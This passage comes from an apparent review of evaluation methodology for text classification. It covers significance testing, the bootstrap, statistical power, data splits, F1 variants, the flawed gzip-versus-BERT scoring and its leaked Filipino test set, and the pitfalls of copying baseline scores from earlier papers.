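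For separately fine-tuned models, 201 disagreements (5.7% of the sentences) are more plausible than 61 (1.7%). Two runs of the same RoBERTa that differed only in their seed disagreed on 4% of the question pairs in QQP. Wang found even more disagreement among language models that generate answers. On many tests, the standard error of the gap between two models was about as large as that of a single model's score. A standard error that large on MR would correspond to roughly 400 disagreements and a z of 1.0.

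The z formula is an approximation that works poorly for small counts. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, calculates the exact coin-toss probability when there are fewer than 25 disagreements. Ali and colleagues followed the same rule in comparing two commercial language models, Gemini and Grok, on 546 test narratives. Only Gemini was right on 17 narratives and only Grok on 6, which gives an exact p-value of 0.035. Yet the models' separate 95% intervals, 87.5 to 92.5 and 85.3 to 90.7, overlap for most of their length.

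### Resampling for macro-F1

McNemar's test applies to accuracy because each document is classified either correctly or incorrectly. Macro-F1 has no such score for a single document. It averages F1 over classes, so one document in a rare class can count for more than many in a common one. On R52, if a class had only one test document, a mistake on it could lower macro-F1 by 1.9 points, because each class contributes 1/52 of the average.

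The paired bootstrap works for any measure. Bestgen (2022), in *Please, Don’t Forget the Difference and the Confidence Interval*, sets out the procedure, which needs only the true labels and both models' predictions:

1. Calculate the difference between the two models' scores on the whole test set.
2. Draw n documents at random from the n test documents, putting each one back before the next draw. Some documents will appear several times, and about 37% won't appear at all.
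3. Score both models on this same draw and subtract.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 between 1,000 and 5,000 times.
5. Sort the differences. The middle 95% of them form the confidence interval.

Bestgen prefers a refined version of the last step that corrects for skewed distributions. The procedure is paired because each draw of documents is used for both models. If each model had its own draw, the interval would be about as wide as for two separate tests.

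The bootstrap is least reliable for rare classes, which can add the most uncertainty to macro-F1. Its interval for macro-F1 is only a rough guide when a dataset has many tiny classes. A class with a single test document will be missing from about 37% of the bootstrap samples, and the researcher has to decide how to score it in those samples. Resampling also can't show how the models would do on kinds of documents that belong to the rare class but don't appear in the test set.

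### What a small test set will miss

When a test finds no significant difference, the methods may be equally good, or the test set may be too small. Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect a real difference of a given size. Researchers often treat 80% as the minimum.

If the new method's true advantage in the MR example with 201 disagreements is 0.6 points, only about 32% of test sets the size of the existing one would produce a significant result. Raising that to 80% would take about 12,700 test sentences, more than the 10,662 in the whole MR dataset. With the existing test set size, the true advantage would have to be about 1.1 points to reach 80%.

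Low power also makes significant results misleading. With 201 disagreements, the observed gap must be at least 0.8 points to be significant. If the true advantage is 0.6 points, every significant result exaggerates it, and the average significant result is about 1.0 point. If journals and conferences favour significant gains, the published gains will be too large even though each team ran its test correctly.

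Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, estimated power for the GLUE tasks. Their method is to assume a true gap and a rate of disagreement, simulate thousands of test sets, run McNemar's test on each, and count how often it detects the gap. They collected 57 claims of a new best result from 14 papers and compared the average gain with the smallest one that a test would detect with 80% power:

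| Dataset | Test items | Smallest detectable gain | Average claimed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC | 1,725 | 1.62 | 0.63 |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 1.02 | 0.57 |
| RTE | 3,000 | 1.23 | 3.89 |
| QQP | 390,965 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

SST-2 consists of film-review sentences, like MR. The average gain claimed on it was a little more than half the smallest gain its test set could reliably detect. Most of the papers reported no significance test on the test set, but Card and colleagues estimated that 46% of the comparisons had adequate power and that about 51% would have been significant. These estimates rely on regressions that predict how often two models disagree, so they are more reliable for the literature as a whole than for any one paper. Card and colleagues recommended enlarging MRPC and SST-2 or no longer using them to compare models. The same reasoning applies to R8, because models make so few errors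 on it.

### Standard, random and harder splits

The calculations so far assume a fixed split of training and test documents. Most benchmarks have a standard split that every paper uses, which keeps the scores comparable. But after years of publications, the methods still in use may be those that happen to suit that split's test documents.

Gorman and Bedrick (2019), in *We need to talk about standard splits*, looked for this effect in part-of-speech tagging, the task of labelling each word as a noun, verb and so on. They retrained six taggers published between 2000 and 2018. On the standard split of a collection of Wall Street Journal articles, every difference between two taggers was significant. When they drew 20 random splits instead, most of the rankings held, but the Stanford tagger was significantly better than LAPOS in only one of the 20. On a subset of the articles with corrected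 labels, the Stanford tagger was never significantly better, and it scored lower in 14 of the 20 splits.

Part of this contrast comes from a stricter statistical threshold. To allow for 20 tests, Gorman and Bedrick required stronger evidence on each random split than on the standard one, so a small real advantage could easily have missed significance. The stricter threshold can't explain the 14 splits in which the Stanford tagger did worse. Gorman and Bedrick concluded that the tagger was overfitted to the standard split, and they recommended random splits for any claim to a new best result.

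Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020), in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, argued that random splits are too easy. Random sampling puts similar texts in the training and test sets, whereas users will apply a classifier to texts collected after it was trained. In one experiment, a small neural network sorted news headlines into five genres. On random splits, it made 68% fewer errors than random guessing would. On held-out headlines from the final year of the collection, it made 62% fewer.

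Søgaard and colleagues also tried an adversarial split, which makes the test texts as unlike the training texts as possible. For the headlines, its estimate was 63%, close to the result for the final year. Putting the longest headlines in the test set gave 72%, even more optimistic than random splitting. On an emoji-prediction task, the adversarial split was far too pessimistic. A harder split therefore isn't reliably more realistic, and they prefer several independently collected test sets.

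Random splits can change the ranking in a results table, which does more harm than inflating every row equally. Søgaard and colleagues removed a part-of-speech tagger's last layer, which coordinates the labels of neighbouring words. On random splits the score fell from 0.962 to 0.952, but on articles from another news source it rose from 0.927 to 0.930. This one reversal shows that random splits can rank the wrong system first, but not how often they do.

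Later work hasn't settled the dispute. *The Effect of Data Partitioning Strategy on Model Generalizability* (2024) cites a speech-recognition study that favoured random over adversarial splits, and attributes the lack of consensus largely to experiments with too few languages, datasets and models. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026), a review, concludes that the right split depends on the purpose of the evaluation. Several random splits can support a claim that one method learns better than another from documents of this kind, but a claim that it will work better on next year's e-mail needs a split by date. Larson and Shah's *Splytters* (2026) introduced a Python library with 31 ways to split a dataset, which makes it easier to try several kinds.

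A researcher who uses new splits has to retrain every method on each one, and cannot compare the results with published scores from the standard split. Reporting results on the standard split as well provides scores that can be compared with published ones.

### Adding the training runs

McNemar's test and the ordinary bootstrap compare two trained models. A claim about two methods also has to allow for the variation between training runs. If a researcher trains each method k times, the variance of the gap between their mean scores is roughly

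T + (s₁² + s₂²) / k

where T is the squared standard error due to the test documents, and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two methods' runs.

For a half-point gain on MR, with five runs per method and a standard deviation of 0.3, the interval based only on the runs was 0.5 ± 0.44. With 201 disagreements, T is 0.4² = 0.16. The runs add 0.036, so the combined standard error is 0.44 and the interval becomes 0.5 ± 0.87. Even with unlimited runs, it would be 0.5 ± 0.78. Counting all 201 disagreements slightly overstates the uncertainty, since some are due to the seeds. Averaging each sentence's result over the runs before calculating T corrects this.

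The larger source of error differs between studies. Bouthillier and colleagues found that the choice of data mattered most. For Kirouane and Petrocheilos's Greek reasoning model, a test of 1,000 items implied a margin of ±3.4 points, but the variation between training runs was about twice as large. A paper that accounts for only one source can therefore miss the larger one.

Prompted models that sample their answers at random benefit most from averaging. According to Wang, if two models each solve about half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval, an unpaired comparison can detect only gaps of about 11 points, and a paired comparison can detect gaps of 8. If each model answers every problem many times, a paired comparison can detect gaps of 2 to 4 points. Ordinary classifiers, such as a trained BERT, gain less because they give the same text the same label every time.

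*The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) extends the bootstrap to both sources of error. Each round draws a new set of runs and a new set of test documents, both with replacement, and calculates the gap between the two methods' mean scores. If both methods start from the same pretrained models, as when one adds a training step to the other, the researcher draws matching runs for both. Otherwise the researcher draws runs separately for each method but still uses the same documents for both. Sellam and colleagues also pretrained 25 copies of BERT with different seeds, because fine-tuning a single published copy many times can't show how much a result depends on that copy. The bootstrap needs a reasonable number of runs, since with only three per method it underestimates the variance between runs by a third.

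### Several datasets

A method that wins on one dataset may lose on another, yet papers usually claim that their method is better in general. Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, points out that the sample size for such a claim is the number of datasets. Adding documents to each dataset makes the individual scores more precise but doesn't increase that sample size.

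Demšar advises against averaging scores over unrelated datasets, because a point on one may not be comparable to a point on another, and one extreme result can outweigh all the rest. A t-test on the differences has the same problems. For comparing two methods, Demšar recommends the Wilcoxon signed-ranks test, which ranks the differences by size, ignoring their direction, then sums the ranks of wins and losses separately. In one example, tuning a decision-tree program improved its score on 10 of 14 datasets, lowered it on two and left it unchanged on two. The ranks summed to 93 for the wins and 12 for the losses, with the ranks of the ties split equally between the two sums. With 14 datasets, the difference is significant if the smaller sum is 21 or less, so the improvement was unlikely to be chance.

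The usual five text-classification benchmarks are too few for a two-sided sign test to reach the 5% level. If two methods are equally good, the probability that one of them wins all five is 2/32, or 0.0625. The single-word SVM's five wins over TextGCN therefore have a p-value of 0.0625, however large the gaps. R8 and R52 also come from the same Reuters stories, so they are less than two independent pieces of evidence. A paper with five benchmarks can make a convincing case for each one, but it has little statistical basis for a claim about text classification in general.

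For comparisons of more than two methods, Demšar recommends the Friedman test, which ranks all methods on each dataset and checks whether their average ranks differ more than chance would explain. If they do, a follow-up test compares pairs. Ranks avoid the problem of scores that aren't comparable across datasets, but they discard the size of the differences. Williams applied the Friedman test to a language model and a graph network on 11 language pairs. The task was to recognize natural switches between two languages. The graph network did better on four pairs, and the p-value was 0.37. The test treated a difference of three examples on one language pair the same as a difference of 39 on another.

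### Many chances to win

At the 5% level, one in 20 comparisons between equally good models will be significant by chance. A table with ten baselines and five datasets allows 50 comparisons with the proposed method. If none of the methods differed, an average of 2.5 would be significant, half of them in the proposed method's favour. Adding variants of the proposed method gives it more chances to get the best score on each dataset. Demšar found that many otherwise excellent machine-learning papers drew conclusions from a grid of pairwise tests without correcting for the number of tests.

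The Bonferroni correction, the simplest, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 50 tests, each p-value has to be below 0.001. On MR with 201 disagreements, that would require a lead of 47 sentences, or 1.3 points, instead of 28. Holm's method gives the same protection but finds at least as many significant differences. It multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one less than that, and so on, and stops at the first result that is no longer significant.

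Ali and colleagues used Holm's method for their four tests. Gemini's lead over Grok had the second-smallest p-value, so they multiplied it by three, which raised it from 0.035 to 0.104. Even the adjusted value may be too low, because Gemini and Grok had the highest and lowest scores of the five language models, which made theirs the largest gap among ten possible pairs.

Correcting for multiple comparisons makes the significance threshold stricter, so tests will miss real gains more often. Authors can limit this by naming one or two comparisons in advance, normally with the strongest baseline, and testing only those. A gain over the weakest row in the table needs no test, since nobody's choice of classifier depends on it.

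### Beyond significant or not

Critics of significance testing object that it turns a continuous measure of evidence into a yes-or-no answer. In the MR example with a gap of 21 sentences, the result is significant with 113 disagreements but not with 117, though the evidence is almost the same. Readers also tend to misread a p-value of 0.03 as a 3% chance that the methods are equally good. The p-value is calculated by assuming that they are equally good, so it can't be the probability that this assumption is true.

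Another objection is that a large enough test set makes any difference significant. QQP has 390,965 test pairs. If two models disagreed on 4% of them, a gap of 0.1 points would be significant (z = 3.1), though few users would notice it. Williams therefore recommends reporting an effect size with the p-value. One option is Cohen's g, the share of disagreements that the higher-scoring model gets right, minus one half. In the MR example, a gain of 21 sentences gives a g of 0.05 with 201 disagreements, the lower limit of a "small" effect, and 0.17 with 61, a "medium" one. Since g can differ this much for the same gain, the gap in points is more useful to someone choosing a classifier.

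Bestgen argues for reporting a confidence interval for the difference instead of whether it is significant. On a set of laptop reviews, a BERT model scored almost 5 points higher than an older neural network, with an interval from 1.3 to 8. The difference is significant, but the gain could be large or barely worth the extra computing. Bestgen also tested whether one component of an emotion-detection system was useful, repeating the experiment 20 times with the data divided differently. The component made a significant difference in seven of the 20. The intervals were more consistent. Their lower end was never more than 0.007 above zero, on a correlation of about 0.8, so none of them gave firm evidence of an important gain.

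An interval that excludes zero is equivalent to a significant result, so researchers can misuse it in the same way. Bestgen also omits corrections for multiple comparisons, arguing that the intervals express uncertainty and aren't tests. That is defensible if readers consider every interval in the table. If a paper highlights only the best interval, that result is as likely to be due to luck as the smallest of 50 p-values.

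Williams recommends Bayesian methods, which give the probability of a difference instead of a yes-or-no answer. The researcher first defines a region of practical equivalence, where differences are too small to matter. For two classifiers, the analysis estimates how often each would be right when they disagree on new documents. By default, shares from about 45% to 55% count as equivalent. If at least 95% of the probability lies inside the region, the models are equivalent, and if at least 95% lies on one model's side of it, that model is better. Otherwise the result is inconclusive.

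For Danish and English, one of the 11 language pairs, McNemar's test favoured the graph network (p = 0.045). The Bayesian analysis gave a 57% probability that the network was meaningfully better and a 43% probability that the models were equivalent, so Williams drew no conclusion. A model of all 11 pairs was also inconclusive for a future pair, with a 74% probability of equivalence.

The choice of region can determine the conclusion. In the MR example with 61 disagreements, the default region gives the new method about a 97% probability of being meaningfully better. But if a one-point difference in accuracy is treated as negligible, as Williams also suggests it might be, the same data give about a 97% probability that the methods are equivalent. Both calculations are correct, so authors need to choose the region before they see the scores, preferably in points of accuracy. The right region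 also depends on the dataset, because a one-point gain removes a fifth of the errors at 95% accuracy but only a twenty-fifth at 75%.

None of these methods can correct an unfair comparison. In the study of mice, Williams scored classifiers by the probability they gave to the right answer. Logistic regression beat an SVM with a p-value of 0.00000000004, and the Bayesian analysis gave a 100% probability of a meaningful advantage. But the raw outputs of an SVM aren't designed to be probabilities. After Williams rescaled every classifier's outputs in the same standard way, the analysis was inconclusive about whether logistic regression was better.

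## Scores computed by different rules

Two scores in the same column of a results table can be computed correctly on the same test documents and still measure different things. "F1" can refer to several formulas, and even "accuracy" depends on what the scoring program counts as a right answer.

Some differences in name are harmless. In single-label tasks, accuracy and micro-F1 are the same number. Micro-F1 pools the decisions for all classes and computes

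F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP counts the correctly assigned labels, FP the wrongly assigned ones and FN the missed ones. Suppose a classifier gets 80 of 100 documents right. Each of its 20 mistakes adds one false positive, for the class it chose, and one false negative, for the class it should have chosen. Micro-F1 is therefore 160/200, or 0.80, the same as the accuracy.

Accuracy and micro-F1 stop being equal if the researcher leaves a class out when computing micro-F1, often "other" or "neutral". Suppose 60 of 100 documents belong to "other" and the classifier gets all of them right. It also labels 20 of the remaining 40 correctly and assigns the rest to "other". Its accuracy is 0.80, but its micro-F1 over the remaining classes is 40/60, or 0.67.

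### Two formulas for macro-F1

Macro-F1 gives every class equal weight, but researchers calculate it in two ways. One is to compute F1 for each class and take the mean. The other is to average precision over the classes, average recall over the classes, and combine the two averages into a single F1:

- Mean of the F1 scores: (1/K) × Σ 2PᵢRᵢ / (Pᵢ + Rᵢ)
- F1 of the means: 2P̄R̄ / (P̄ + R̄)

Here K is the number of classes, Pᵢ and Rᵢ are the precision and recall for class i, and P̄ and R̄ are their averages. In *Macro F1 and Macro F1* (2019), Juri Opitz and Sebastian Burst showed that the two results can differ by as much as 0.5 and can rank classifiers differently. A small example with 50 sports articles and 50 politics articles is enough to reverse a ranking:

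| | Classifier X | Classifier Y |
|---|---|---|
| Sports articles labelled correctly | 50 of 50 | 32 of 50 |
| Politics articles labelled correctly | 10 of 50 | 32 of 50 |
| Accuracy | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Mean of the F1 scores | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| F1 of the means | 0.68 | 0.64 |

Classifier X labels almost every text as sports. For politics, its precision is perfect but its recall is only 0.20, so its F1 is 0.33. Averaging precision and recall across classes before computing F1 hides this weakness, because the high precision for politics offsets the low precision for sports, and the high recall for sports offsets the low recall for politics. The F1 of the means is never lower than the mean of the F1 scores, and it inflates the scores of classifiers whose errors mostly go in one direction.

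The Python library scikit-learn computes macro-F1 as the mean of the per-class F1 scores. A homemade script may use a different formula, so its row may not be comparable with one from scikit-learn even if both are labelled "macro-F1". In two-class tasks, "F1" may also mean the score for the positive class alone, which for classifier X is 0.71 if sports is the positive class and 0.33 if politics is. Authors can prevent this confusion by printing the formula or naming the library function.

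### Several labels per document

Multi-label tasks add a third kind of average, sample-based F1, which computes F1 for each document and averages the results. Suppose a classifier predicts one label for each of two documents, and both predictions are correct. The first document has one correct label in total, and the second has nine. Their F1 scores are 1.0 and 0.2, so sample-based F1 is 0.60. Micro-F1 pools the ten correct labels, of which the classifier found two, and gives 4/12, or 0.33. Sample-based F1 suits a user who wants most documents handled well, while micro-F1 gives more weight to documents with many labels.

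A multi-label classifier also needs a rule for how many labels to assign. Usually it estimates a probability for each label and assigns the labels whose probability is above a threshold, often 0.5. That threshold is rarely the best one for F1. Suppose the probabilities are accurate and micro-F1 is currently F. Assigning one more label with probability p of being right adds 2p on average to the numerator of F1 and 1 to the denominator. This raises the score only if 2p exceeds F, so the best threshold is about half the best achievable F1. A classifier that can reach 0.6 should assign labels with probabilities above about 0.3, and a threshold of 0.5 would lower its score. Macro-F1 may need a different threshold for each class.

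These threshold adjustments can change scores by more than the gaps in a results table, as happened with Lin and colleagues' SVM. If researchers adjust only the proposed method, part of its lead comes from the threshold. The comparison is fair if they use the same procedure for every row and choose the thresholds on validation data. Assigning each document its k most probable labels, where k is the document's true number of labels, would be unfair in a more basic way because it uses part of the answer.

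### Classifying text with a file compressor

*“Low-Resource” Text Classification* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a much-discussed paper, reported scores that depended on the right answers in a similar way. It proposed a classifier with no trained parameters, built from the file-compression program gzip, and reported that the classifier beat BERT on all five datasets chosen to be unlike BERT's pretraining data. The datasets were news in Kinyarwanda, Kirundi and Swahili, Filipino tweets, and Chinese news spelled in Latin letters.

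Gzip shortens a file by replacing repeated strings with references to their earlier occurrence. If two texts share many words and phrases, compressing them together takes little more space than compressing one of them. Jiang and colleagues turned this into a measure called normalized compression distance:

distance = (J − S) / L

The distance between two texts is (J − S)/L, where J is the compressed length of the two texts joined together, S is the smaller of their separate compressed lengths, and L is the larger. Raschka (2023) gives an example with "hello world", which compresses to 31 bytes, and "some text some text some text", which compresses to 33. The two joined together compress to 43 bytes, so the distance is (43 − 31)/33, or 0.36. The second text joined to a copy of itself still compresses to 33 bytes, so its distance from itself is zero.

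To classify a test text, the program measures its distance to every training text, finds the k nearest and takes the most common label among them. Jiang and colleagues set k to 2 on every dataset. This is an odd choice, because two neighbours either agree or tie. In a summary of the criticism in *Low-Resource Text Classification*, Ericsson (2023) explains that if the closer neighbour breaks the tie, the result is always the same as with k = 1.

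### Two guesses instead of one

Ken Schutte found the flaw in the scoring program and described it in a blog post. When the two neighbours had different labels, the program counted the text as correct if either label was right. The method was therefore allowed two guesses in these cases, while a trained model such as BERT was allowed one. Top-2 accuracy, which counts two guesses, is a legitimate measure only if every row of the table uses it.

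Sinai, who reimplemented the method in the programming language Julia, counted the cases on AG News, which has four classes:

| Labels of the two nearest neighbours | Test texts | Credit under the published rule | Expected credit with one random guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 6,003 | 6,003 | 6,003 |
| Different, one of them right | 1,117 | 1,117 | 558.5 |
| Different, neither right | 136 | 0 | 0 |
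| Both the same wrong label | 344 | 0 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 7,600 | 93.7% | 86.3% |

The lower score moves gzip from third to eleventh among the paper's 14 methods on AG News.

Opitz (2023), in *Gzip versus bag-of-words for text classification*, derived a general correction. Let A be the number of texts for which both neighbours are right, T the number for which exactly one is, and n the size of the test set. The optimistic accuracy O breaks every tie in the method's favour, and the pessimistic accuracy P breaks every tie against it:

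O = (A + T)/n and P = A/n

A random guess between two labels is right half the time, so it earns A + T/2 correct texts on average. Therefore

expected accuracy = (A + T/2)/n = (O + P)/2

Opitz's derivation assumes that every tie includes the right label, but the result doesn't depend on this, because ties between two wrong labels count as errors under any rule. With more neighbours, three or more labels can tie, which lowers the chance of a right guess to one in three or less, so the simple average no longer works.

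The published rule added T/2n to the expected score, so it raised scores most on datasets where neighbours often disagreed and one was right. The increase was about 15 points on Ohsumed, compared with five on R8.

### What happened to the wins over BERT

Opitz recalculated the gzip scores, took BERT's from the original paper, and added a linear SVM on TF-IDF word counts at default settings:

| Dataset | BERT | gzip, two guesses | gzip, expected with k = 2 | gzip, k = 1 | Linear SVM |
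|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinyarwanda news | 0.838 | 0.891 | 0.828 | 0.835 | 0.889 |
| Kirundi news | 0.879 | 0.905 | 0.807 | 0.858 | 0.899 |
| Swahili news | 0.897 | 0.927 | 0.842 | 0.850 | 0.899 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.868 | 0.685 | 0.563 | 0.607 | 0.853 |
| Ohsumed | 0.741 | 0.484 | 0.331 | 0.362 | 0.681 |
| R8 | 0.982 | 0.954 | 0.905 | 0.915 | 0.974 |
| R52 | 0.960 | 0.892 | 0.833 | 0.851 | 0.949 |
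| Mean | 0.881 | 0.820 | 0.730 | 0.754 | 0.878 |

The correction lowers gzip's mean by nine points and removes its wins on all three African-language datasets. On Swahili news, gzip goes from leading by three points to trailing by more than five. On Kinyarwanda news, gzip with one neighbour trails BERT by 0.3 points, which is well within the test set's margin of error.

Opitz did not test the Chinese news dataset. Schutte did, in *Reimplentation of npc_gzip of gzip + knn*, and got 0.973 for gzip with two guesses and 0.951 with one neighbour. Jiang and colleagues had reported 0.975 for gzip and 0.952 for BERT, so gzip's win over BERT becomes a near tie when only one neighbour is used.

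The random guess may be too harsh a correction, because it ignores which neighbour is closer. Using only the closest neighbour raises the mean to 0.754. A larger k can also help. On AG News, Sinai reached 90.0% with ten neighbours and a better way to break ties, which would put gzip eighth of 14. But Sinai found that setting by comparing test scores, so 90.0% is slightly optimistic.

The linear SVM beats BERT on all three African-language datasets, by five points on Kinyarwanda news. BERT's pretraining was mostly useless on these datasets, so beating it was a weak test. Jiang and colleagues included logistic regression on TF-IDF counts in their table of English datasets but not in the table with gzip's wins. If they had included it there, even the uncorrected gzip score on Kinyarwanda news would probably have looked unremarkable, since it is only 0.2 points higher than the SVM's.

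Opitz also replaced compression with a simpler distance, based on the share of distinct words two texts have in common. Under the corrected rule, this distance scored 1.4 points higher than gzip on average, so compression seems to add little beyond word matching.

Part of the original claim holds when labels are scarce. With five training texts per class and one neighbour, gzip scores 0.340 on Kinyarwanda news, compared with BERT's 0.240. It also scores higher on Swahili news, 0.426 to 0.396, but BERT's 95% interval there is ±0.096. It scores lower on Kirundi news, 0.350 to 0.386. BERT may have had too little training. The paper lists no separate few-shot settings for it, and the five epochs listed for these languages would amount to about 25 training steps on Kinyarwanda news. The linear SVM beats both methods on all three datasets, with scores from 0.461 to 0.639.

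### A test set that was the training set

Jiang and colleagues reported an accuracy of 0.998 for gzip and 0.979 for BERT on the Filipino dengue tweets. Schutte compared the files and found that all 3,951 distinct test texts also appeared in the training data. A nearest-neighbour classifier can then find an exact copy of almost every test text and use that copy's label, and with one neighbour it scored 0.999. Opitz therefore reported the Filipino scores in brackets and left them out of the means.

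The mistake was in the script that loaded the data from Hugging Face, not in the gzip code. The dataset included 500 test texts, but the script opened the training file a second time instead. A user called selfhwa reported the problem in *Test data split maybe wrong?*, and sabilmakbar corrected the script in *Fix the file pointer in Dataset Loading for Test Split*. Anyone who used the script before the correction could have published inflated scores.

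Every method in that column had access to the same copied texts, so the overlap did not favour gzip by design, but some methods benefit more from copies than others. Nearest-neighbour methods store each training text and can look it up. FastText has to compress what it learns into a small set of weights, and it scored only 0.870. A ranking on this data therefore mainly reflects how well each method memorizes.

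Kirundi news has a milder version of the problem. Of its 698 distinct test texts, 631 (90%) also occur in the training data. In Kinyarwanda news, 24% do. Gzip's 0.858 on Kirundi news with one neighbour is surprisingly low given so many copies. Some copies probably have different labels from the originals. Swahili news has almost no overlap (0.5%), so its comparison with BERT is the cleanest of the three.

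### The authors' account

Jiang and colleagues had partly disclosed their scoring rule. In an appendix, they said they set k to 2 for all the nearest-neighbour methods and reported "the maximum possible accuracy" for each. A reader who knows the code will recognise this as a fair description of breaking every tie in the method's favour. The appendix also suggests that they scored the table's other nearest-neighbour rows the same way. One of these methods, which uses sentence embeddings from a relative of BERT, beats fine-tuned BERT on a set of Yahoo questions, 0.782 to 0.768, without any training on the task. The appendix therefore suggests that the rule gave all the nearest-neighbour methods an advantage over the trained ones, whereas Sinai considers it an advantage for gzip alone.

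The researchers acknowledge in the same appendix that they tuned the neural baselines on the test set, and that this could only overestimate those models' accuracy. This bias works in the opposite direction from the first. There is no reason to expect the two to cancel, because choosing among a few settings on thousands of test texts usually adds much less than the five to 15 points that the second guess added.

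The lead author also replied to the criticism on GitHub. Sinai refers readers to that reply but still objects to the paper's "utilisation and defense of an unfair accuracy method". The authors' strongest defence is that an upper bound is a legitimate number to report, and they did use the word "maximum". But they put the upper bound in the main tables next to ordinary accuracies, without a label, and based the claim about BERT on that comparison. *Code for Paper*, the description page for their software package, explains how to calculate accuracy but doesn't mention ties.

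### What the paper showed and what took the code

A careful reader could have found two warning signs in the appendix, though neither appears in the main tables. The choice of k = 2 makes the handling of ties decisive, and the phrase "maximum possible accuracy" should have led the reader to ask how the researchers broke ties.

The Filipino score was suspicious for another reason. Some tweets in that dataset have several labels, and Jiang and colleagues kept one of them at random. No classifier can predict a random choice from the text, so an accuracy of 0.998 is hard to believe unless such tweets are very rare or the classifier had access to the test labels. Two other nearest-neighbour methods also scored above 0.99, on tweets that average only ten words. TensorFlow's catalogue page for the dataset, *dengue filipino*, gives 500 test examples in its description but 4,015 in its table of splits,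 exactly as many as for training.

Readers could not have discovered the two-guess rule from the tables or the 14 lines of code printed in the paper. That code chooses a single label and generally breaks ties by picking the lower class number, which is arbitrary but doesn't use the right answer. Running it would have exposed a discrepancy, since Raschka got 88.9% on R8 with the printed method and 91.3% when the closer neighbour broke ties, compared with the published 95.4%. Finding the reason required the separate scoring program, which Jiang and colleagues had released. Confirming the overlap in the Filipino data required the data files, because the paper's table of datasets lists 500 test texts, the number the dataset's creators had intended.

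## Numbers copied from earlier papers

Gzip's published accuracy on Kinyarwanda news, 0.891, counts correct second guesses. If a researcher copies that figure into a new table, the table has the same problem, and a later correction to the original won't change the copy. Copied rows are common. Scherp and colleagues took 47 of the 58 rows in their survey's table of single-label results from earlier papers and ran the other 11 for the survey.

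### Reasons to copy

The obvious reason to copy numbers is to save computation. Running all 58 methods five times on five datasets would take 1,450 training runs, some for models with billions of parameters. Other results are almost impossible to reproduce. Scherp and colleagues found no code for the graph method MHGAT, and OpenAI has withdrawn text-davinci-003, the GPT-3.5 version used for several rows.

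Copying can also be fairer to the baseline, because authors who copy a score can't undertune the baseline themselves. A method's developers know how to train it and want it to score well, while a rival has less reason to try hard. For example, when Adhikari and colleagues reran the hierarchical network HAN on Yelp reviews, they scored 2.6 points lower than its developers had, though the data split may have differed.

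This argument only works for scores from a method's own developers. None of the survey's Ohsumed scores for BERT comes from BERT's developers, and several come from papers promoting another method. These scores range from 60.46 to 73.54, and an author can copy any of them. Developers' own scores can be too high if they come from the best of many seeds.

### When a copied score is comparable

Sebastiani's three conditions (the same documents and classes, the same split and the same measure) apply to copied scores too. The preprocessing and the model version also have to match for copying to be sound.

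Preprocessing is easy to overlook. *Graph Convolutional Networks for Text Classification* (2018), which introduced TextGCN, describes removing stop words (very common words such as "the") and words that occur fewer than five times, except on the MR dataset. Removing these words does little harm to a method that counts words, but an encoder model processes whole sentences and may do worse when words are missing. Lin, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BertGCN*, followed TextGCN's procedure for a model that joins BERT to a graph network. They don't specify whether they used the filtered text for their plain BERT baseline, so another researcher can't be sure of matching its preprocessing.

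Model names can also be ambiguous. "BERT" may mean the base or the large version, and in the survey large scores 1.2 points higher than base on Ohsumed but 1.4 points lower on 20 Newsgroups.

The name TextGCN covers both a transductive and an inductive way of training. On the same split of Ohsumed, *BertGCN* reports 68.4 for the transductive version, and the survey reports 56.32 for the inductive one. An author who copied the 68.4 into a table of inductive methods would overstate the inductive version's accuracy by about 12 points.

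### What the survey left out

Scherp and colleagues list the papers whose scores they refused to copy, grouped by reason. Some papers appear under more than one reason.

| Reason for exclusion | References listed | Likely effect on a copied score |
|---|---|---|
| Only other datasets | 35 | No column to put it in |
| Changed number of classes | 3 | Higher with fewer classes |
| Different or self-drawn split | 11 | Higher or lower |
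| Split not reported | 3 | Unknown |
| Fewer training examples | 8 | Lower |
| Added outside knowledge | 1 | Higher |
| Different measure | 2 | Higher or lower |

Changing the number of classes affects some methods more than others. On the Reuters stories, BERT-base scores 1.9 points higher with eight classes (R8) than with 52 (R52), while a convolutional network with GloVe word vectors scores 8.1 points higher. BERT's lead over the network shrinks from 8.6 points with 52 classes to 2.3 with eight.

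A different split changes both the training data and the difficulty of the test. The standard split of 20 Newsgroups is by date, whereas a random split would more often put a post in the training set and a reply quoting it in the test set, which makes the test easier. If a paper doesn't report its split, readers who copy its scores into their own table can't tell whether the scores are too high or too low for a fair comparison.

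A baseline score copied from a study with few training examples is usually too low for a fair comparison with a new method trained on the full training set. Copying a score on the wrong measure can also cause a large error. On RCV1-V2, a collection of news stories with 103 topics, the same BERT-base runs have a micro-F1 of 86.38 and a macro-F1 of 67.89, so copying the wrong one would make the baseline off by more than 18 points.

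Scherp and colleagues did not adjust scores for such differences. If a method had usable scores on some datasets but not on others, they kept the row and omitted the unusable scores. Three cells in the MR column contain "d. f." instead of a number, meaning the earlier paper used a different version or split of the dataset. This is more informative than a blank because readers learn that a score exists and why it was omitted.

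The last column of the table gives each row's source so that readers can look up the original experiment, but it can contain mistakes. The table credits the logistic-regression scores to the paper that introduced HeteGCN, while the text of the survey credits them to the paper on HyperGAT, another graph method. For the main BERT-base row, one table lists the source as an earlier paper by two of the survey's authors and another lists it as "our experiment", so a reader could mistake one set of runs for two.

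### Two identical rows

The survey by Scherp and colleagues includes four sets of scores for RoBERTa-base in its comparison of learning rates. Two are identical on all five datasets: 83.8 on 20 Newsgroups, 97.8 on R8, 96.2 on R52, 70.7 on Ohsumed and 89.4 on MR. Scherp and colleagues credit one set to *BertGCN*, with a learning rate of 0.00004. They credit the other to a 2023 paper by Yu, Li and Feng that introduced AM-RoBERTa, and for this set they list no learning rate but note special preprocessing.

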